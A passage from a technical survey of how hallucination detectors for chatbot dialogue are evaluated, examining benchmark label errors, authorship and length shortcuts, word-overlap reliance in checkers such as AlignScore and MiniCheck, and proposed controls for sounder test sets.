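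Errors in the "supported" half of a test set can distort a detector's score. Suppose a test has 100 human replies labelled "supported" and 100 altered versions labelled "hallucinated", but 62 of the human replies are in fact hallucinated. A flawless detector would flag those 62 and all the altered replies. The test would count the 62 correct flags as false alarms, giving the detector a precision of 0.62 and a balanced accuracy of 0.69. A detector that flagged every altered reply but accepted every human one, including the 62 hallucinated ones, would get a perfect score. If opinions and personal statements were not counted as hallucinations, about 30% of the human replies would still be hallucinated, and the flawless detector's balanced accuracy would be 0.85.

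Chatbots trained on these conversations can't be relied on for correct replies either. GPT2 hallucinated in 81.2% of its responses after training on Wizard of Wikipedia. So someone has to label each response, as BEGIN's annotators did. The cheaper alternative is to ask a language model to write hallucinations on purpose and label each response according to what the model was asked to write.

### Errors written on request

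The dialogue part of *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) has 10,000 examples from OpenDialKG, a collection of human conversations with knowledge supplied as short triples. ChatGPT received the dialogue history, the knowledge and the human reply, and was told to write a plausible but wrong version of the reply. The instructions described three kinds of error from Das and colleagues' list, all of which involve wrong names from outside the triples. ChatGPT wrote two versions, one with the instructions given all at once and one with them given step by step, and then picked the more plausible.

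The label on each dialogue example depends only on who wrote the response, "supported" for the human and "hallucinated" for ChatGPT, and no person assigned it. Li and colleagues report high agreement between annotators (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.811), but for a separate part of the benchmark, which contains 5,000 ChatGPT answers to general requests.

The human replies are again a weak point. *Neural Path Hunter* also uses OpenDialKG, and more than half of the human replies there mention unsupported names. As a detector, ChatGPT labelled 72.4% of the dialogue examples correctly, which leaves about 2,760 errors. Li and colleagues count 891 missed hallucinations, so the other 1,870 or so must be mostly human replies that ChatGPT flagged as hallucinated. That is a false-alarm rate of about 37%, but some of those flags may have been correct, since human replies can also contain unsupported names.

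A second weakness matters more for trained detectors. People wrote all the supported replies and ChatGPT wrote all the hallucinated ones, so a classifier can score well by distinguishing ChatGPT's prose from a crowdworker's.

### Natural and requested errors side by side

*HalluDial* includes both kinds of error, so the two can be compared. It starts from 4,094 FaithDial conversations, whose human-edited replies contain far fewer hallucinations than the wizards' originals.

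| Part | Who wrote the responses | Number | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Five chatbots, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-70B | 91,785 | GPT-4, which marked 21,706 (23.6%) as hallucinated |
| Induced, contradicting the passage | GPT-4, on request | 18,357 | The request |
| Induced, adding unsupported content | GPT-4, on request | 18,357 | The request |
| Reference | FaithDial's human editors | 18,357 | FaithDial |

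GPT-4 labelled the spontaneous responses using a prompt that contained the passage, the dialogue history, FaithDial's reference reply and three worked examples. *HalluDial* does not compare GPT-4's labels with human ones. The Cohen's kappa of 0.902 it reports comes from a different task, in which three annotators, one of them GPT-4o, judged whether detectors had explained their flags correctly on 850 responses.

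The version of GPT-4 that labelled the responses was also tested as a detector, this time without the reference reply or the examples. Its accuracy on the spontaneous responses was 82.2% and its balanced accuracy was 66.5%. If the test portion has the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, GPT-4 found only about 37% of the hallucinations it had marked earlier. The reference reply may have helped it notice real errors during labelling, or may have led it to mark harmless differences from the reference as hallucinations. Only human labels could show which explanation is right.

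The next table compares balanced accuracy on the two kinds of error. *HalluDial* trained HalluJudge, a Llama-2 model, on 60% of its dataset, including examples of both kinds.

| Detector | Spontaneous | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54.8% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4 (the version that labelled the data) | 66.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 81.8% |
| HalluJudge | 58.3% | 98.6% |

The three general models were not trained on HalluDial, so their gaps of 13 to 19 points between the induced and spontaneous parts suggest that requested errors are easier to spot. HalluJudge's gap is larger, at 40 points, probably because in the induced part, as in HaluEval, people wrote every supported reply and a language model wrote every hallucinated one. In the spontaneous part, the same five chatbots wrote both kinds, so authorship is a much weaker clue to whether a reply is hallucinated.

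HalluJudge's score on HaluEval's dialogue examples fits this explanation. Its balanced accuracy there was 82.6%, even though the conversations were different from those it had trained on and a different model had been asked to write the errors. This was far higher than its score on ordinary responses to the conversations it had trained on.

The researchers later used HalluJudge to measure how often chatbots hallucinate. For the five chatbots that produced the spontaneous responses, it gave an average hallucination rate of about 6%, whereas GPT-4 had marked 23.6% of their responses as hallucinated. HalluJudge's test results imply that it catches only about 18% of spontaneous hallucinations, which is enough to explain the difference.

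*DiaHalu* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses human labels. Language models produced multi-turn conversations in a range of domains, without anyone inducing errors, and people annotated the results. The labels therefore do not depend on the writer or on GPT-4's judgement. But besides claims that a passage does not support, DiaHalu counts errors about the world, incoherence and self-contradiction. A detector that compares one response with one passage cannot find these, so it may score low on DiaHalu only because it checks for fewer kinds of error.

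### Finding and removing giveaways

Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, looked for such clues in their own data and tried to remove them. Their dataset concerns assistants that call a tool, such as a weather service, and then answer the user from its output. It has 37,135 training examples and 11,606 test examples. An answer can be correct, contradict the output, add something unsupported, offer a service that no available tool can provide, or leave out something the user asked for. (An incomplete answer may still be fully supported, so the last category is not a hallucination in the narrow sense.)

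To create a contradiction, a language model or a program usually changes the tool's output and leaves the answer unchanged. In one example, the tool converts a colour code, and the answer correctly gives the red value as 184. The altered output has 95 instead, so the answer now contradicts it. The original pair stays in the dataset as a correct example. Because both pairs contain the same answer, a detector that reads only the answer can't tell them apart.

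Other errors required new text in the answer, and that text could reveal the error. Ivanov and colleagues found that 99% of the answers with an impossible offer ended with the phrase "Would you like...". They reworded these endings and added similar offers to correct examples, along with tools that could fulfil them. They also found that answers with unsupported additions were longer than correct ones and incomplete answers were shorter.

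To control for length, they paired such answers with correct versions. Each correct version keeps the answer word for word, and therefore its length and style, but changes the source to support it. For example, "The museum opened in 1932 with a show of Dutch paintings" is hallucinated when the passage gives only the dates. The correct version would pair the same sentence with a passage that also mentions the Dutch show.

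This is the most carefully constructed of the four datasets, but it has gaps. Editing the tool's output may move the traces there, since random values can look odd next to the values around them, and a detector given only the output might do well. Ivanov and colleagues don't report results for a classifier given only the answer or only the output, so it is unclear how much the remaining traces reveal about the labels.

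Language models also did most of the quality control. Three models checked each test example, and Ivanov and colleagues kept the 90.6% that at least two accepted. The models were shown the label they were checking, which may have made them more likely to accept it. Ten people then reviewed 50 examples each. The share of labels they accepted ranged from 90% for impossible offers to 97% for correct and incomplete answers. These figures measure how often reviewers agreed with the dataset's labels, not how often they agreed with each other.

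For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues had four small chatbots answer 2,500 of the same dialogues normally, and two language models labelled the 9,163 responses. Incomplete answers made up 32.7% of the natural errors and 22.2% of the deliberate ones in the test set, while impossible offers made up 23.3% of the natural errors and 32.2% of the deliberate ones. Ivanov and colleagues consider the two mixes close enough to use the deliberate errors as a stand-in for natural ones. However, a similar mix of types doesn't guarantee similar difficulty, and *HalluDial*'s results show that deliberate and natural errors can differ greatly in difficulty.

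### Taking the passage away

Removing the source from test examples can show whether a detector needs it. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained the language model DeBERTa-v3 on 21,000 HaluEval examples from all three tasks, giving it the question or dialogue history, the source knowledge and the response. They then tested the same detector with the knowledge and again without it.

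| Task | F1 with knowledge | F1 without knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Chundru and Biswas conclude from the overall drop that the detector performs "genuine entailment reasoning". The results for the separate tasks don't support this for dialogue, where the score falls by only 0.03. Summaries account for most of the overall drop.

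Flagging every dialogue response as a hallucination gives an F1 of 0.67. The trained detector scores 0.15 higher with the knowledge passage and 0.12 higher without it, so by this rough measure it keeps four-fifths of its advantage when the passage is removed. Most of the signal must therefore come from elsewhere, and ChatGPT's style is an obvious candidate. The detector could also be detecting replies that fit the dialogue history badly, or using facts from its original training, such as that Christopher Nolan, not Steven Spielberg, directed a particular film. Those last two abilities are useful, but neither involves checking the response against its passage.

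ChatGPT's results in *HaluEval* support the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues gave it facts retrieved from Wikipedia, its accuracy rose from 62.6% to 76.8% on question answering but only from 72.4% to 73.8% on dialogue. This is weaker evidence, since the retrieved facts may not have matched the triples the reply was based on.

However, removing the passage at test time can't by itself show that the detector ignores the passage when it is present. The detector may have learned to use both the passage and style, and rely on style only when the passage is missing. Replacing the passage with one that reverses the correct label, as in ToolHACE's twins, would be a better test, because a detector that relied on style would give the same label as before.

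A drop in score when the source is deleted doesn't demonstrate entailment reasoning either. A detector that only counted the words a summary shares with its source would have nothing to count, so its score would collapse too. The fall from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries shows that the detector uses the source, but it could be using it only to count shared words.

Some of the drop may also come from the change in input, since every training example included knowledge. A second detector trained without knowledge would show how well the other clues work alone, and it might well score above 0.79. The size of the dialogue drop is also uncertain. If dialogue makes up a third of the 4,500 test examples, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about two points. Another training run might also produce a detector that depends more or less on the passage. In the paper's separate experiment on the amount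 of training data, a detector trained on the full set reached an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.915 in the main test.

### Before and after training on HaluEval

Chundru and Biswas also tested a DeBERTa-v3 classifier trained on MNLI but not on HaluEval. Its AUROC across the three tasks combined was 0.65, which rose to 0.977 after training on HaluEval. The untuned classifier can't have learned the cues left by HaluEval's construction, so its score is a better measure of how well ordinary entailment skill works on these examples, though long inputs and an unfamiliar format may have lowered it. The gain from training combines what the detector learned about checking responses with what it learned about HaluEval's construction, and results on HaluEval alone can't show how much each contributed.

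Chundru and Biswas applied the trained detector to SciFact, which pairs biomedical claims with evidence from research abstracts and contains no dialogue. Its AUROC was 0.515, about chance. Its accuracy of 0.349 and F1 of 0.517 are the same as if it had flagged all 106 test claims.

The AUROC of 0.515 on SciFact after training on HaluEval is what one would expect from a detector that had mainly learned to recognise ChatGPT's writing, but the subject matter is also partly responsible. The same language model reached only 0.582 after training on SciFact's own 484 examples, whereas a model with biomedical training reached 0.808. There is no SciFact result for the untuned MNLI classifier. A score clearly above 0.515 would mean that training on HaluEval had damaged an ability the classifier already had.

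The same confusion can distort measurements of a chatbot's progress. Chundru and Biswas trained a small chatbot to prefer HaluEval's reference answers to the hallucinated ones, and their detector's estimate of its hallucination rate fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. They acknowledge that the detector and the chatbot learned from the same pairs. A chatbot that learned only the style of the reference answers would also improve on this measure. FaithDial's critic similarly scored chatbots trained on FaithDial too favourably.

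### Length and other text-only clues

The length of an answer can help predict whether it is labelled wrong, even without a source to check it against. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this on three collections of factual questions, none of them dialogue. Two chatbots, Llama and Mistral, answered after seeing five examples, and GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against a reference. Longer answers were more often wrong. Length alone had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.77 and 0.73.

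The labelling method can make length look far more informative than it is. Many earlier studies labelled an answer wrong if it shared too little text with the reference. If the reference is "1813", a full sentence giving 1813 as the year of *Pride and Prejudice* may count as a hallucination because of its extra words. On one collection of questions, which Mistral answered without examples, length had an AUROC of 0.934 with labels of this kind, but only 0.634 with GPT-4o-mini's labels for the same answers.

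Length is partly a legitimate signal, since a longer response contains more claims and has more chances to get one wrong. But when hallucinations are written on request, their extra length can also result from the instructions. *The Illusion of Progress* found the same tendency towards longer hallucinations in HaluEval. *HalluDial*'s prompts allowed a hallucinated reply to be up to six words longer than the reference. That limit prevents extreme differences in length but still allows a consistent one, and a few extra words are easy to notice in short conversational replies.

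Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, used another text-only baseline to examine claims that a chatbot's internal states reveal its hallucinations. Their baseline measures how similar an answer's words are to those of the reference answer. On 500 of HaluEval's question-answering examples, it had an AUROC of 0.98, as good as most of the internal-state methods that did well there.

This figure doesn't show that the label can be predicted from the response alone, because the baseline also has access to the reference answer, which a detector in use would not have. A correct answer that is itself the reference will naturally match it best. A more informative result in the paper is that one internal-state detector had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the chatbot wrote its own. These results also come from question answering, so they aren't estimates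 for dialogue, but they show how far a score can fall when the test doesn't use prepared pairs.

### Controls for a sound test set

The most informative control is a response-only baseline, a classifier trained and tested on the responses without their passages. If it scores well above chance, the responses contain clues to their labels, and a full detector's score means little until it is compared with the baseline's. Gupta and colleagues ran a version of this control on DialFact with their claims-only classifier, but they trained it on AugWow. Training it on part of DialFact would have made the control stricter.

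An overlap-only baseline tests whether shared words alone can predict the labels, as Ding and colleagues' word-overlap scores did for BEGIN. It should be scored in both directions, since high overlap could predict either label. Chundru and Biswas found that the similarity between a HaluEval response and its source had an AUROC of about 0.38 and called this nearly random, but reversing the score would give about 0.62.

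The easiest way to match lengths across labels is to use every response twice, once with each label. The museum example can be used to build a small set in which overlap doesn't help predict the label either.

| Knowledge passage | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1932 and closed for repairs in 1998. | The museum opened in 1932. | Supported |
| The museum opened in 1932 and closed for repairs in 1998. | The museum opened in 1998. | Hallucinated |
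| The museum opened in 1998 and closed for repairs in 1932. | The museum opened in 1932. | Hallucinated |
| The museum opened in 1998 and closed for repairs in 1932. | The museum opened in 1998. | Supported |

All four responses have five words and a word overlap of 1.00. Each response is supported once and hallucinated once, so a classifier that reads only the responses or only the passages can't beat chance. The length of the copied text is still a clue, because the supported responses copy five words in a row and the hallucinated ones only four. Rewording the response as "It has welcomed visitors since 1932" removes that clue.

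Natural responses don't come in such sets, so researchers can instead compare supported and hallucinated responses of similar length, and report the two baselines next to each detector's results.

The last control is to test the detector on a chatbot whose responses were not in its training data. *HalluDial* splits its examples at random, so all five chatbots appear in both the training and the test portion. Holding one out would show whether a detector had learned to recognise errors or the habits of particular chatbots. The held-out chatbot has to write the supported responses as well as the hallucinated ones. If researchers added another model's errors to HaluEval but kept the human replies as the supported half, a detector could still succeed by distinguishing human writing from machine writing.

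## Whether newer checkers still depend on shared words

Since 2023, researchers have trained specialised checkers to judge whether a source supports a claim, and have prompted general language models, called LLM judges, to do the same. Both usually beat ordinary entailment classifiers on broad benchmarks. But shared words predict the right answer for most claims, so a checker can score higher on average and still fail on Response A, which rewords its passage, and Response B, which copies the passage but swaps the dates.

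### AlignScore

AlignScore, from 2023, is built on RoBERTa, like many entailment classifiers, and differs mainly in its training data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes this data in detail. AlignScore's developers converted datasets for seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, fact verification and paraphrase detection, into 4.7 million pairs of a context and a claim. For question answering, the passage became the context, and a language model merged the question and answer into a claim. To create false claims, the developers hid the answer in the passage and had T5 guess it. Some guesses matched the real answer, so some true claims are mislabeled.

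AlignScore uses SummaC's averaging rule but splits the source into larger chunks, of about 350 tokens each. Like SummaC, it can therefore miss one bad sentence among good ones.

Some of AlignScore's training pairs should discourage it from relying on shared words. They include pairs from PAWS, a paraphrase dataset in which the two sentences share most of their words but often differ in meaning. AlignScore reaches an AUROC of 0.983 on PAWS, but since it was trained on that dataset, this may be no more informative than BERT's perfect score on HANS after training on HANS templates.

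Small edits can still make the checker score claims wrongly. When Wang and colleagues changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in a claim about Napoleon's wife, the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. When they removed the comma from "2,000 ft" in a correct claim about mountains, it fell from 0.98 to 0.02. These are two selected examples, and simple word counting doesn't explain the difference between them, since both edits introduce a string that the source lacks.

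Wang and colleagues also trained an improved version, LIM-RA, on about a tenth as much data, which they cleaned and supplemented with examples containing altered names and numbers. The table compares both checkers with the entailment classifier that Steen and colleagues modified to ignore small talk. All figures are AUROC on the dialogue sets in the TRUE benchmark.

| Detector | BEGIN, early version | DialFact | Q² set |
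|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier, unmodified | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.798 |
| AlignScore | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.791 |
| LIM-RA | 0.808 | 0.838 | 0.827 |
| Entailment classifier, modified | 0.793 | 0.925 | 0.894 |

On dialogue, AlignScore is only about as good as an ordinary entailment classifier from the same period. The modified classifier is clearly better on two of the three sets.

### MiniCheck

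In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) argued that NLI datasets lack two difficulties found in checking a language model's output. One sentence may contain several facts, and the support for a single fact may be spread over several sentences. They used GPT-4 to create training examples with both difficulties.

In the first procedure, GPT-4 writes documents for a given claim. If the claim is "The museum opened in 1932", GPT-4 first writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "The museum opened in the same year as the railway station" and "The railway station opened in 1932". It then writes a document that supports the claim by conveying both sentences in its own words, and another that doesn't support the claim because it leaves one of them out.

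The second procedure starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage from a document in one sentence. The researchers then delete the passage's sentences one at a time and check automatically whether the remaining text still supports the summary. Both procedures can pair the same claim with a document that supports it and one that doesn't, so the label is hard to predict from the claim's wording alone.

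The resulting 14,000 examples were noisy. When three of the researchers labelled 80 of them, the automatic labels matched their agreed answers about 79% of the time. The main version of MiniCheck is a T5 model with 770 million parameters, trained on these examples and 21,000 difficult pairs from ANLI. It has only two labels, supported and unsupported, so it merges neutral with contradiction.

On the ten datasets of the original LLM-AggreFact benchmark, MiniCheck had an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. A model of the same size trained on all of ANLI reached 61.4%. Trained without its synthetic examples, MiniCheck fell to 59.9%. Part of that loss came from a badly placed threshold, because tuning the threshold for each dataset raised the weaker version to 69.1%, compared with 75.1% for the full one.

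The synthetic data should train a checker to accept claims with indirect support and to reject unsupported claims that share many words with a document, but word overlap remains a useful cue. Leaving out evidence often removes shared words, so for a given claim, the document with more overlap will tend to be the supporting one. In the museum example, removing the sentence with "1932" lowers the claim's word overlap from 1.00 to 0.80. The two procedures also create errors by removing evidence rather than rearranging facts, so they produce few errors like Response B.

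### What LLM-AggreFact contains

Tang and colleagues built LLM-AggreFact from ten existing datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. RAGTruth later became the eleventh, and the benchmark now has 29,320 test claims.

| Material | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | AggreFact-CNN, AggreFact-XSum |
| Summaries of interviews and city council meetings | TofuEval-MediaSum, TofuEval-MeetingBank |
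| Long answers to questions, some from search engines | ClaimVerify, ExpertQA, LFQA |
| Reasoning steps and ChatGPT claims | REVEAL, FactCheck-GPT |
| Sentences from Wikipedia with cited sources | WiCE |
| Answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data | RAGTruth |

None of these datasets contains replies to a conversation partner. The interviews and meetings serve only as source text, and the claims come from summaries that language models wrote about them. A checker that scores well on them can check claims against a transcript, but it may still fail on a reply such as "Yes, it did, and I love that place!"

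Nearly all of the benchmark's errors arose naturally, which avoids the giveaways of hallucinations written on request. Tang and colleagues also report that contradictions are rare in it, whereas most unsupported claims in DialFact contradict their evidence.

### Accuracy at high and low overlap

Godbole and Jia tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck, including Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, on the benchmark's validation data. Counting RAGTruth's four parts separately gave them 14 datasets. They grouped these by task and divided each group's claims into five bins by ROUGE-2 precision, which measures shared word pairs.

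For each bin, they measured the share of supported claims each checker accepted and the share of unsupported claims it caught. Unlike the F1 scores that Dziri and colleagues compared on BEGIN, these rates don't depend on the mix of labels.

The checkers were worst at catching unsupported claims with high overlap. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of these. All five also often rejected supported claims that shared few word pairs with the document. Response B would lead to the first kind of error and Response A to the second, and both kinds occur in LLM judges as well as in trained checkers.

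The result is stronger evidence of where the checkers fail than of why. Errors in mostly copied text may be subtler. Each bin also mixes datasets, so differences between bins may partly reflect differences between datasets. AggreFact-CNN's news summaries tend to stay close to the article, while AggreFact-XSum's paraphrase heavily.

| Checker | CNN: unsupported caught | CNN: supported accepted | XSum: unsupported caught | XSum: supported accepted |
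|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 29% | 98% | 79% | 72% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 31% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| MiniCheck, T5 version | 41% | 90% | 63% | 73% |

If CNN claims fill the high-overlap bins, the gap between these two datasets could produce much of the trend. CNN claims are whole summaries averaging about three sentences, whereas XSum summaries have one. A checker may therefore miss an error in a CNN summary because the other sentences are correct, rather than because the summary shares many words with its source. Splitting the results by overlap within each dataset would help separate these explanations.

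### Similar accuracy, different flags

Two checkers can have the same accuracy but flag different claims. Godbole and Jia measured agreement by dividing the number of claims that both checkers flagged by the number that at least one flagged. If each flags 75 claims and 50 are the same, agreement is 50/100, or 50%. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had average balanced accuracies within about a point of each other, yet their agreement was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. A developer who reads only the flagged responses could draw different conclusions about a chatbot's mistakes depending on the checker.

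The estimated hallucination rates differed even more. The next table gives them for one language model's summaries of interviews. GPT-4-turbo and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck had almost the same balanced accuracy on this dataset, 68.5% and 68.8%.

| Unit | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck, RoBERTa version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 19.2% | 6.3% | 15.7% | 31.4% |
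| Whole summaries | 49.0% | 19.2% | 40.4% | 78.8% |

The errors grow for whole summaries because one flagged sentence is enough to flag the summary.

RAGTruth's answers to questions are closer to what a chatbot writes from a retrieved passage. Human annotators judged 3.6% of the claims in Llama-2-70B's answers to be unsupported, but GPT-4-turbo flagged 21.0% of the claims and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 26.2%. Even if GPT-4-turbo caught every unsupported claim, at most about 17% of its flags could be correct.

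Checkers also made errors when comparing systems. For each pair of systems, Godbole and Jia tested whether the human labels showed a statistically significant difference and whether the checker gave the same result. GPT-4-turbo was wrong for 26% of pairs on average, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B for 20%. These two checkers either missed a significant difference or reported one that the human labels didn't show, but they never reversed one.

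### Cutting up long documents

A checker with a short input limit has to split a long document and accept a claim if any chunk supports it. To isolate the effect of chunking, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and again on chunks of about 500 words. On documents longer than that, chunking lowered the share of claims it accepted by about six percentage points on average. The drop was largest on WiCE, where it accepted 84% of supported claims with the full document but only 63% with chunks. With chunks, it also caught slightly more unsupported claims, 91% instead of 87%.

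They then compared each claim's word-pair overlap with the whole document and with its best chunk. When the best chunk had less overlap, chunking changed more than 10% of verdicts from supported to unsupported on eight of 11 datasets, while fewer than 5% changed the other way. Chunking may have separated two pieces of evidence, but it also removed some of the matching word pairs, so a checker that counted word pairs would behave the same way.

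Few passages in BEGIN are likely to reach 500 words, so chunking matters less for those dialogues. It could matter for a chatbot that answers from several search results at once.

### Correcting the estimated rates

Godbole and Jia tested three corrections on RAGTruth with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Each used human labels for one system's outputs to correct the estimates for five others. The first applied the formula that adjusts the flagged rate for a detector's known error rates. The second chose the threshold at which the flagged rate matched the hallucination rate in the human labels, and the third chose the threshold with the best balanced accuracy. The table shows the average error in the estimated hallucination rate, in percentage points.

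| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Formula | Threshold matched to the rate | Threshold for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Matching the threshold to the hallucination rate helped on all four. This makes false alarms and missed hallucinations cancel out in the total, so the estimate can improve without the individual flags becoming more accurate. Tuning for balanced accuracy made every estimate worse. Balanced accuracy weights the two labels equally, so when hallucinations are rare, tuning for it adds many false alarms to catch a few more hallucinations.

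The formula's poor average comes largely from bad calibration data. On the CNN/DM summaries, its average error was 65.6 points when the labeled summaries came from GPT-3.5-turbo, which made unsupported claims only 0.8% of the time. That is too few errors to estimate reliably how many the checker catches. With labeled summaries from Llama-2-13B, which was wrong 9.6% of the time, the formula's error was 1.8 points, about half the error without correction. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the system with the fewest errors.

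### Easy and hard cases

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone. The features included shared word pairs, the share of names that occur in the source, the share of new words, similarity between sentence embeddings (numerical representations of the text), and the ratio of the source's length to the summary's.

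They used this network to sort test examples by difficulty. An example was easy if the network's prediction was correct and confident, hard if the prediction was wrong but not among the network's least confident, and medium otherwise. They then tested six metrics, including SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini prompted as a judge.

All six checkers did best on the easy examples and much worse on the hard ones. Scores fell sharply for SummaC and for QuestEval, a metric that generates and answers questions. They fell less for MiniCheck, GPT-4o-mini and UniEval, another trained checker, but these three still did poorly on the hard examples.

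Reliance on surface features would produce a drop like this, but two other causes could contribute. Hard examples include errors in nearly copied text and free paraphrases, which take more careful reading. They are also more likely to be mislabelled. Suppose the network correctly predicts the true label for 80 of 100 examples, and annotators mislabel 5% of examples at random. If every example counts as either easy or hard, 4 of the 23 hard examples (17%) are mislabelled, compared with 1 of the 77 easy ones. Even a perfect checker would then appear to do worse on hard examples.

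### Real corrections and harmless edits

A second experiment avoids much of this problem by comparing versions of the same summary. Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with the source and had then corrected with small edits. They also had a GPT-4 model make edits that should not change the facts, such as paraphrasing, replacing words with synonyms, reordering sentences or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source. A good metric's score should rise after a correction and barely change after a harmless edit.

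GPT-4o-mini came closest to this ideal. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. The other four metrics' scores often rose as much for an irrelevant source sentence as for a real correction, or more. MiniCheck and UniEval also gave lower scores when a summary was reworded with a negation but kept the same meaning. One such edit changed a statement that an author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day to say that the author "did not realize" it was not on that day.

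Adding a sentence can raise AlignScore and SummaC scores partly because both average over sentences, and a well-supported sentence raises the mean. A chatbot's response could score higher in the same way if it quoted the passage correctly before adding an invented detail.

### Scores raised by empty sentences

Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether text with no facts could raise a score. They looked for word pairs common in highly rated summaries and arrived at the fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a full sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

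SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck gave these phrases alone scores more than 0.2 above the original summaries' average. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. The gain was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by stronger and weaker language models. GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed.

In one selected example, AlignScore's rating of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76, crossing a threshold of 0.5. In another, MiniCheck's rating of a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

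Shared words can't easily explain these gains, because few news articles or transcripts contain the phrase "the document discusses". The checkers seem to associate certain kinds of wording with support. Phrases that chatbots often use, such as "according to the article", could have a similar effect, but Ramprasad and Wallace tested summaries, not dialogue responses.

### When a judge already knows the answer

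GPT-4o-mini was the most robust metric in these experiments, but a general language model also relies on knowledge from its training. Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether that knowledge can override the source, using Wikipedia claims, false variants of those claims, and documents rewritten to support the false variants.

In the museum example, the original passage gives the opening date as 1932 and a rewritten passage gives 1951. A judge given the rewritten passage should rate "The museum opened in 1951" above "The museum opened in 1932", even if 1932 is the real date. GPT-4o-mini rated the true but unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of such cases, compared with 0.2% for unsupported summaries when the source was accurate. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries also shrank when the source contradicted what it had learned.

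A rate of 3.1% is still low, but the test was fairly easy because it checked only which summary scored higher. A deployed judge has to accept or reject a single response, so it could accept the true but unsupported response in many more cases, even if it would give the supported one a higher score.

Two studies found related problems outside dialogue. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) had language models grade answers to questions using altered reference answers. The models often failed to follow the new reference, but this problem almost disappeared when it agreed with their existing knowledge, so the failures probably came from that conflict rather than an inability to follow instructions. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), which tests claims about court opinions, language models too often accepted unsupported claims that were legally plausible or matched well-known doctrine. They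 noticed contradictions more reliably than information missing from the source.

This weakness matters for any detector that counts true but unsupported statements as hallucinations. It is also a risk when a chatbot's source is newer than the judge's training data. If a tool reports that the museum now closes at six, a judge trained on the old closing time of five may flag the correct response. Entailment classifiers also learn some facts in training, so they could have the same weakness, but Ramprasad and Wallace ran this test only on GPT-4o-mini.

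### Checkers from 2026

The models in these experiments are now old. By November 2026, the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard went to decision models, which choose between fixed answers and give a probability for each instead of writing text. The highest published average was 79.45%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for a system they sell, which breaks a claim into parts and combines the verdicts of two decision models and a general language model.

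Hobbs and Hinson don't split their results by word overlap, but they report each dataset separately. The table repeats the earlier comparison between the two kinds of news summary, using test data instead of validation data.

| Checker | CNN: unsupported caught | CNN: supported accepted | XSum: unsupported caught | XSum: supported accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision model alone | 37% | 97% | 75% | 77% |
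| Second decision model alone | 33% | 98% | 62% | 85% |
| GauntletScore | 58% | 95% | 85% | 65% |

The two decision models show the same pattern as GPT-4-turbo. They miss about two-thirds of the errors in CNN summaries, although these rates are imprecise because there were only 57 unsupported summaries. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the errors that GauntletScore caught and the first decision model missed were mostly swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, and a writer the article never names. Swapping sides is the same kind of error that Response B makes.

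GauntletScore's gain also supports the explanation that errors are harder to detect in long claims. It correctly judged 15 CNN summaries that the first decision model got wrong, and eight of those depended on checking the summary one sentence at a time. This left less correct text around each error without changing how familiar the words were.

GauntletScore also still rejects supported claims, 35% of them in XSum and 29% in WiCE. In a sample of its WiCE errors, it was usually too strict, such as when it rejected a fair paraphrase or objected to a trivial missing detail. AI agents read that sample and no person checked their work, so it is weak evidence of how often paraphrase causes these errors.

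*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol on 2,675 RAGTruth responses. GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's decision model both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%, but they made opposite kinds of errors. The last column applies their error rates to a chatbot that hallucinates in 10% of its responses.

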